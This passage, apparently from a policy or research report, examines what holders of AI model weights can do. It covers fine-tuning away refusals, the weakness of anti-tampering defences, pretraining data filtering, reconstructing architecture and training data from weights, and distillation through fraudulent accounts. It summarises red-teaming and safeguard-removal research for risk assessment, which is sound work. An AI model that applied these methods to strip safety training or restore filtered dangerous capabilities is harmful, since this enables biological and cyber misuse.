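The five defended models did little better than the rest. One defence reduced the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87. Another reduced it by 0.12 but made the model much less useful, even before any tampering. The defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the same model without the defence. Part of that drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

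Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.1, and those models' harmfulness scores still averaged at least 0.70 after malicious tampering.

Developers of these defences usually report better results than outside testers do. Casper and colleagues find that the developers' papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas the best defences that outsiders have tested withstood only several hundred training steps.

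Some of this gap comes from the units. A training step is one adjustment of the model's weights, made after it processes a batch of examples. If each batch holds 16 examples, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples, so an inventor who claims "thousands of examples" and a tester who reports "several hundred steps" may be describing the same amount of training. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the review, give both figures in steps, which makes the disagreement look larger. But units can't explain the whole gap, because tens of thousands of examples would still be well over a thousand steps at that batch size, and Casper and colleagues report that outsiders have undone leading methods within dozens of steps.

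How well a defence against tampering works depends largely on how strong the attack is. Several developers designed their defences to stop a weaker attacker than the one in *TamperBench*, so *TamperBench* also tested a much milder attack, with little training and mostly harmless examples. Once tuned against this attack, a defence called Booster reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

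An inventor's claim can be accurate for the attacks the inventor tried, but someone with a copy can choose any attack and keep trying in private until one works. So the outsiders' lower figures are a better guide to how hard it would be for a thief to remove the safety features.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If retraining can uncover whatever a model knows, a developer can try to keep it from ever learning dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* is the main test of this idea. The tenfold improvement that Casper, one of its two lead authors, described in his 2025 talk came from this project.

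O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model got the full dataset. For the others, the researchers used software to flag documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, and left these documents, about 8% of the total, out of the main stage of pretraining. For the last 50 billion tokens, they again removed every flagged document for one version, but for another they kept those that a small classifier classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

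The researchers then tested the models on biology related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. On an existing multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In this format the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

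The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid those other defences.

Ten thousand steps took only 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Hyperstack's discounted rate for the older H100 is $2 an hour per chip, so a similar run might cost around $100. The computing needed for each token grows roughly with the number of weights in use. K3 uses 104 billion at a time, about 15 times as many as these models, so the same amount of text might cost one or two thousand dollars on a model like K3, plus the overhead of coordinating many chips. A company could afford a run hundreds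 of times longer, and *Deep Ignorance* doesn't establish whether a filtered model would withstand that.

Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier, because even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The harder part for the holder may be finding the right text to train on. They consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is, and it probably varies by subject, since published papers are easy to collect but some laboratory skills have never been written down.

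Filtering can also be bypassed without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, along with the abstracts. The filtered models did well because the abstracts contained the answers they had never learned. Adding a second defence, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But combining retraining with supplied text defeated every defence the researchers tested.

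How much this matters depends on what the holder could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A model that lacks knowledge of the field may also be worse at finding the paper. Human experts search their field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test on large ones.

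For closed models, this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a filtered model and keep the sensitive material in a separate database that only trusted customers could use. Someone who stole the weights would then get the filtered model without the database.

Many researchers now regard filtering as the best safeguard for open-weight models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. That is a low standard, since refusals can be removed for a few hundred dollars. The endorsement is also not fully independent, because Casper was a lead writer of the agenda and also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the review of open problems.

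### What a million dollars can add

OpenAI ran a more expensive test before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a holder who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training software to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security.

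Removing the refusals was again the easy part. After an extra stage of training, the model refused almost none of the unsafe requests and scored about as well as before on tests of general ability.

Making the model more capable was harder. It improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more skilled. It beat a human expert baseline on written questions about biological threats, but not on finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored slightly higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On separate tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

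In computer security, the extra training achieved very little. The original model had not refused any of the security tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained version did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

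According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the finding contributed to its decision to publish the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their specialist datasets were small and their tools were simple. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

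The refusals in OpenAI's model had offered almost no protection, so OpenAI could be reassured only because the model had limited abilities for an attacker to unlock. Someone holding a stronger model could expect to remove its refusals in much the same way. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and by July 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that AI systems had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse.

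Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also checked whether filtering gpt-oss's pretraining data had helped. The company had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. The team trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability, and OpenAI had not halved its biology data. The team expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models performed about equally.

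This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams filtered their data differently. O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document from the main stage of training, along with many harmless ones. A model that gets half the usual amount of biology may still learn most of the subject. Casper and colleagues also conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and complain that developers rarely publish enough detail for a proper comparison.

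### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The Indian Express reports that the company removed material related to computer security from the training data while keeping the model's general programming skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

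Moonshot had noticed that its model got better at finding software flaws with more post-training. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that the company attributed this to security material in its training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed this material, then compared the filtered model with an unfiltered version on an internal test of recently discovered flaws in Linux and two widely used programs for running JavaScript. The filtered model solved 81.0% of the problems, and the unfiltered one solved 90.5%. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified the results.

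The table also includes scores on two other security tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These scores come from the company's results, published in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A dash means neither outlet gives a score.

| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4 | 15.0 |
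| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 |

Filtering doubled the share of problems that the model failed to solve, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as K3. The unfiltered version had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Someone who wants a capable hacking tool therefore gets most of that improvement without having to undo the filtering. However, Moonshot kept the model below the leading closed models on the two other tests, which fits its stated aim.

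The modest effect is unsurprising, since fixing and exploiting software flaws take many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions about filtering.

Moonshot also filtered later in the process than O'Brien and colleagues did. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from the reinforcement-learning tasks. IT之家 describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a large amount of further reinforcement learning and some changes to its attention layers. If so, the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining and missed only some later training on it. That might make the lost skill easier to restore than the biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models had never been trained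 on the material.

Anyone with enough chips can now try to raise the filtered model's score from 81.0% back to 90.5% by retraining it. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot released the weights on 4 November under a licence that lets users modify the model and pass it on. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. Moonshot's two scores do not show what that recovery would cost, because they measure two finished models and not how the filtered one responds to retraining.

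### The test that would settle it

Removing a model's refusals exposes capabilities it already has, and evidence from 2023 to 2026 consistently shows that a small company, and often one person, can afford to do it. Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data requires the holder to do part of the developer's training, because the goal is the model the developer would have built with that material included.

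To find out how large that part is, researchers would need two large, current models that differ only in whether the developer filtered the training data. An outside team would retrain the filtered model on several budgets, such as $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million, each of which would also have to pay for collecting the training material. At each budget, the team would measure how much of the gap between the two models it had closed, both with and without giving the model reference documents, and check whether the retrained model had kept its other abilities. The developer would need to release only the unfiltered model's scores, not the model itself.

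Moonshot already has such a pair, but the 9.5-point gap is small, and programming and hacking skills overlap too much to give a clear result. A better test would use biology, with a filter as thorough as the one in *Deep Ignorance* and a model as large as K3. If spending $1,000 closed most of the gap, filtering would be only a slightly better safeguard than refusals, and having the weights would be enough. If spending $10 million left most of it open, a thief who wanted the missing knowledge would gain little from the copy and would still have to do much of the work of training a model from scratch.

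## What the weights reveal about how they were made

To build a successor, someone holding the weights would have to repeat all of the developer's training, not just the part that restores missing knowledge. The weights file gives them some help, since it shows nearly the whole architecture, and researchers have recovered useful amounts of post-training data from some models. It reveals much less about pretraining and nothing about failed experiments.

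### Working out the architecture

A weights file is a collection of tables of numbers, each with a size and usually a name. Even without the names, a reader could guess what many of the tables do from their sizes and order, according to one reply in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network made of many similar layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part has four square tables, whose sides equal the network's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent a token). The feed-forward part has two tables, each as wide as the network and four times as long. Ignoring some very small tables, the count is:

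attention = 4 × width²

feed-forward = 2 × (width × 4 × width) = 8 × width²

whole network = 12 × layers × width²

Suppose a holder finds 96 repeating groups of tables, and the square ones measure 12,288 by 12,288. The formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters. Those are the dimensions of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 as having 175 billion. Most of the difference comes from a table with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary, which adds 0.6 billion.

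Some design choices have no table of weights. A holder of Kimi K3's weights could count its 896 experts, but the number used for each token, 16, is set in the code. GPT-3 divides its attention into 96 "heads" that work side by side, and its tables would be the same size if it had 48. The activation function, a fixed formula the network applies to intermediate results, has no weights either. Developers usually record these choices in the code or in a small settings file, which a thief might not get.

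The holder can test a guess by running the model on ordinary text and checking how well it predicts the next token. The same reply suggests trying each standard activation function in turn. Suppose there are ten unknown settings with five options each. Trying every combination would take nearly 10 million runs, which is far too many. Testing one setting at a time would take only 50, but this works only if each correct guess improves the predictions while the other settings are still wrong.

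Guessing also fails if the developer invented a calculation that nobody else knows to try. Another person in the thread therefore guessed that the work could take anywhere from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many novelties the architecture contains. The high end assumes that the holder has to reinvent the algorithms. The same person recalled that outsiders needed a fair amount of work to get Google's Gemma running properly, even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. But both people thought that a thief who could take the weights would probably get some of the code too, which fits Nevo's view that the architecture is a minor obstacle.

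### Traces of the training process

The weights file holds the result of training, but it doesn't list the data sources, their proportions or their order, the settings of the training run, or the practice tasks used in post-training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes the same limit for scientists. Open weights are enough to answer many questions about how a model works, but questions about the effect of its training data often require the data itself or copies of the model saved earlier in training.

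The order of training can be complicated. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models trained on up to six data mixtures, one after another. The early mixtures were 70–80% web data, and the one used for the final 100 billion tokens was 20% instruction data. Someone who opened K3's file would find one set of weights and no sign of the nine specialist models that Moonshot trained first.

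A holder can borrow some of the missing settings from other developers. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the leading open models with published recipes have settled since 2025 on mainly the same optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), similar optimizer settings, and several hundred training tokens per active weight. At 300 tokens per active weight, a model with K3's 104 billion active weights would need about 31 trillion tokens. These recipes are public, so this information doesn't make having the weights more valuable.

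Training settings leave traces in the weights. In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen datasets, optimizers and other settings. They then trained other networks to predict those settings from the weights, and found that even a small stretch of consecutive weights carried a lot of information about the settings. The method can only choose from a list of known options, in this case five datasets and three optimizers, and it needs thousands of example networks. Theirs had at most about 390,000 weights each, and nobody could afford to train thousands of models the size of K3.

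A general-purpose AI model can also try to read the weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that had learned to play Atari games, and it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. Claude did worse at identifying what language models were trained on. Kundu trained three small ones, one each on English, Python code and Japanese in Latin letters, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts.

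Kundu was repeating a study by Takehi and colleagues at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra named the correct language in all six attempts on three similar networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may guess a well-known dataset because it is a likely answer, without having understood the weights. Guessing doesn't easily explain correct answers for three different languages, so Astra may have read something from the weights. But these networks had only about 7 million weights, and K3 has roughly 400,000 times as many.

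### Estimating the data mixture

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually comes with the model and gives a clue to its training data. Developers often build it by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were common in that sample. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a method that calculates which mixture of sources best explains the order. The result applies to the tokenizer's sample, which may differ from the model's training data.

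*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's mixture of training data from text that the model generates. A separate classifier sorts the text by type of source, and the researchers correct for its typical mistakes, such as confusing the programming languages C and C++. The estimated and true mixtures overlapped by 79–95% for six broad categories, 62–66% for 17 narrower ones, and 30% for the 87 programming languages in one coding model.

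They also tested the method on OLMo-3, from a family of models whose developer publishes the training data. The last column of the table shows the true training data mixture of OLMo-1B, an older model in the same family.

| Source | OLMo-3, true share | OLMo-3, estimated share | OLMo-1B, true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.9% | 75.4% | 81.1% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| GitHub (code) | 7.1% | 12.4% | 13.4% |
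| StackExchange | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| ArXiv (research papers) | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% | 0.1% |

The estimate overlaps with the true mixture by 86%, but assuming that OLMo-3 had the same mixture as OLMo-1B, without examining OLMo-3 at all, would have scored 88%. Much of the score comes from knowing that language models train mainly on web pages. The share of books changed most between the two models, and the method missed most of that change. Luo and colleagues add that heavy post-training may distort the estimates. Almost any model that a thief would want has been heavily post-trained.

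Another approach starts from the weights themselves but covers only fine-tuning. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small, old models, BERT and GPT-2, on sets of 5,000 examples that mixed categories in known proportions. They estimated the proportions from how the weights had changed. Their best method was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, while guessing equal shares was off by 15.4. The method requires samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data and a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models often publish that earlier version, but someone who stole a closed model might have only the finished one.

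*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) reports predicting pretraining mixtures from weights better than earlier methods did, but describes its tests as small-scale stand-ins for the real problem.

### Getting the data back

Even a perfect estimate of the data mixture would not give the holder the training text. The main pretraining dataset for OLMo 2 takes up 22.4 terabytes, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The version of the model with 13 billion weights takes up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The dataset is therefore around 860 times larger, and the model can hold only a small part of it word for word.

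In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models to measure how much of 200 books they had memorised. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. Even that threshold requires a model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

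Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, and it reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words. This matters a lot in copyright lawsuits but helps very little in rebuilding the model, since anyone trying to do that could buy the book. The test also required copies of the books, so it is better at confirming that a known text was in the training data than at discovering unknown ones.

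Fine-tuning data is easier to approximate because there is much less of it. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searched public text for passages that would push the weights in the same direction. They were looking for substitutes that would train the model about as well as the original examples, not for the examples themselves.

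In their main test, Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label them, and used them to retrain GPT-2. The retrained model sorted news stories into four topics with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.6% when trained on randomly chosen passages and 88.3% when trained on the real data. The method therefore closed 64% of the gap. It closed 41% on a task with 14 topics and 33% on judging film reviews. They assumed that the holder had the earlier version of the model and knew the optimizer and the number of training steps. The largest model they tested had 3 billion weights.

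Barbero and colleagues recovered text closer to the original data. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls what text goes into it, including the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Developers usually introduce these markers during post-training, so a model given only the opening marker tends to produce text resembling its post-training examples. The team generated a million samples from OLMo 2 this way and compared them with the real examples by meaning. Some differed from a real example only in details such as the numbers in a maths question. Comparing exact wording would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches.

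They then trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples. Across eight tests, it usually did about as well as a model trained on the real data, and sometimes better. It scored lower on competition mathematics (17% versus 21%) and much lower on following precise instructions (50% versus 66%).

The same approach worked for practice problems from reinforcement learning. The team trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 57,000 problems, extracted a new set of the same size from the trained model, and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the extracted set. The second model did about as well as the first on four mathematics tests. In both experiments, the team used Google's Gemini 2.5 to clean up the extracted data, so some of the data's quality may have come from Gemini.

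Later work suggests such results may understate what the weights contain. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) used reinforcement learning to extract training data from a model, and detected that data more reliably than earlier methods at every stage of training.

### How far this is from a recipe

A holder of the weights could rebuild some kinds of post-training from recovered data, but post-training needs a pretrained model to start from. Pretraining is the expensive part of building a model from scratch, and a rough estimate that three-quarters of the data came from the web is little help with it. The builder would still have to collect trillions of tokens, choose which pages to keep, and decide what order to use them in.

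The practice problems that Barbero and colleagues recovered were also easy to reproduce, because each was a short question and an answer. A long programming task may also need files, working tools and a program that checks the result. The model doesn't have to write these out during training, so extracting them would probably be much harder.

Failed experiments add to the cost of developing a model, and DeepSeek's figure for its final V3 training run left them out. Someone who knows the finished design can skip part of that research, so the design may be the most valuable thing in the file for a skilled rival. The developer may have run many expensive tests to choose the number of experts and the layout of the attention layers, and the rival gets the results without paying for the tests. But the file doesn't show why the developer made those choices, so the rival may have to run new tests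 before changing the model's size or moving to different chips.

Having a model's weights reduces the cost of designing and post-training a new model, though nobody has measured by how much. It barely reduces the cost of pretraining. This supports RAND's distinction between using a model and being able to build one.

### Secrets the model may have learned

Banerjee's exception, a model that has learned trade secrets from its developer's internal documents, could weaken that conclusion. A commenter on his post doubted that companies put their methods into the training data, or that anyone could get them out by asking.

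How much could be extracted probably depends on whether the model was trained on the documents during pretraining or fine-tuning. If they were a tiny part of the pretraining data, the results on books suggest that the model would retain little of their exact wording. It might retain much more if the company had fine-tuned it on internal code and reports to make it a better assistant for its own staff. Even a short secret can be valuable, and a model could describe a technique correctly without reproducing any document.

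The holder would still have to tell real secrets from plausible inventions. A model trained on thousands of public papers can give a convincing account of how its developer might have trained it, much as Claude kept answering "English". Small training runs could show whether a suggested technique works, though each takes time and chips.

One reply is that no public evidence shows that anyone has extracted trade secrets from a model on a useful scale. The memorisation experiments don't provide any, but they didn't test for it. Cooper and colleagues used published books, and Barbero and colleagues used post-training data that the developers had already released. The risk is probably greatest for models that a company keeps for its own staff, which are also the ones Banerjee thinks are worth stealing.

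A developer that publishes its full recipes could test both questions before its next release. It would give the weights, without the recipe, to one outside team and nothing to a second team of equal skill. Both teams would train a new model from scratch on the same budget and could use any published research. The first team could study the weights and question the model, but couldn't train on its answers, because a paying customer could try that without the weights. Before handing over the weights, the developer would add descriptions of several unpublished techniques to the model's training data, some in pretraining and some in fine-tuning, then later check which ones the first team had found. The weights would serve as a usable recipe if the first team matched the second team's model at a much lower cost, say half.

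## Building a second system from the first one's answers

Someone who can't work out how a model was trained can still use it as a teacher, by training a second model, called the student, on its answers. This is called distillation, and both paying customers and thieves can attempt it. Distillation can greatly improve a pretrained model, but it doesn't replace pretraining. The student's safety depends mostly on whoever trains it.

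### How the training works

The developer needs a student that can already handle language, and a large set of prompts that exercise the skills it wants to copy. It sends each prompt to the teacher and saves the answer. The student then predicts each token of the saved answers from the ones before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's answers. With enough examples, the student starts to handle new prompts much as the teacher would.

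At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. Suppose only three tokens are plausible. The teacher gives them 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Then:

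KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851

Training tries to push this number, the loss, towards zero.

Someone who holds the weights can calculate the full sum, because running the model produces every probability. A customer usually sees only the token that the teacher picked, so the loss has to be −ln(q) for that token. In the example, this is 0.69 if the teacher picked the first token and 1.61 if it picked the third. Averaged over many answers, this loss differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so it pulls the student towards the same probabilities. But each answer is a noisy sample. To estimate the third token's 10% probability with a standard error of one percentage point, the customer would need 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01² = 900 answers to the same prompt, while the holder gets the exact figure from one run.

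The student learns from many similar prompts, so the noise averages out and customers don't have to repeat each prompt 900 times. The full probabilities therefore help most when examples are scarce. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) measured this benefit in a speech recognition model in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. When trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels, the model classified 44.5% of the test sound frames correctly. With the same 3% and a teacher's probabilities, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% it achieved with all the data.

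The holder can match probabilities token by token only if the two models share a vocabulary. If the student uses a different tokenizer, the holder has to work out how the two vocabularies correspond, or train the student on the text alone, as a customer would.

### What a thief gets that a customer doesn't

Hidden reasoning is probably a bigger problem for a customer than the missing probabilities. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and companies hide much of that text, which is very useful for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes saved transcripts less useful to a distiller. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that, in early results, its safeguards cut the data distillers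 could collect by 90% to 99%. These safeguards would not limit what someone with the weights could collect.

Refusals also limit what a customer can copy. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, tried to copy Claude Fable's computer security skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. Someone who stole the model could first remove its trained refusals and then collect answers on any subject.

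One advantage a customer has over a thief is being able to switch to a newer model when it is released, while the thief has to keep learning from the stolen version. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

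Early attempts at distilling chatbots looked more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But targeted tests showed that imitation had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on subjects the training examples barely covered. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the raters often missed their mistakes. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from starting with a better base model than from collecting more imitation data.

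Distilling reasoning worked much better. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, which it had made by training Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also gave a Qwen model of the same size extensive reinforcement learning without examples from R1, which took much more computing, and that model scored only 47.0%.

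Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues needed even fewer examples in *s1* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The Qwen model's score on the same contest rose from about 27% to 50%, or 57% when the researchers also made it keep working longer before answering.

A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics. Qwen must have learned most of what it needed during pretraining, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length and check its steps. The same reliance on pretraining explains why the 2023 students did so badly on factual questions. Imitating ChatGPT's style could not give them facts that were missing from both their pretraining and the examples.

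These methods soon spread through Chinese industry. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found Chinese companies developing software to automate distillation, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

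### The accusations of 2026

American suspicions about DeepSeek go back to 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, mainly on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, and used some of them to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

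Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the counts or see how many exchanges the companies trained on.

The accusations grew over the following months. In April, a White House memo warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote to the senior senators on the Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

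On 22 July, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken the day before of "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Neither man published the evidence.

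That month, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts also had doubts, objecting that Fable had come out too shortly before K3 to be the main source of its abilities. Anthropic's September report attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but says its campaigns targeted the Opus models, a tier below Fable. The only attempt on Fable that the report describes in detail is Zhipu's. Moonshot could therefore have distilled Claude on a large scale without Fable playing much part. Its statement about architecture could also be largely true, since a developer can design and pretrain its own model and then use answers from another company's model in post-training.

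In September, three American security agencies supported the allegations in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and EconoTimes quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry calling them "groundless and legally unsound".

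Reuters's sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its account being believed, and the dispute can't be settled from the number of exchanges alone.

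### How much the exchanges add

If each exchange contains 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation come to 32 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of the 31 trillion or so that pretraining a model like Kimi K3 might take. The table applies the same assumptions to Anthropic's later counts, which are all minimums.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Share of 31 trillion |
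|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | 16 million | 32 billion | 0.1% |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.0% |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.15% |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.08% |
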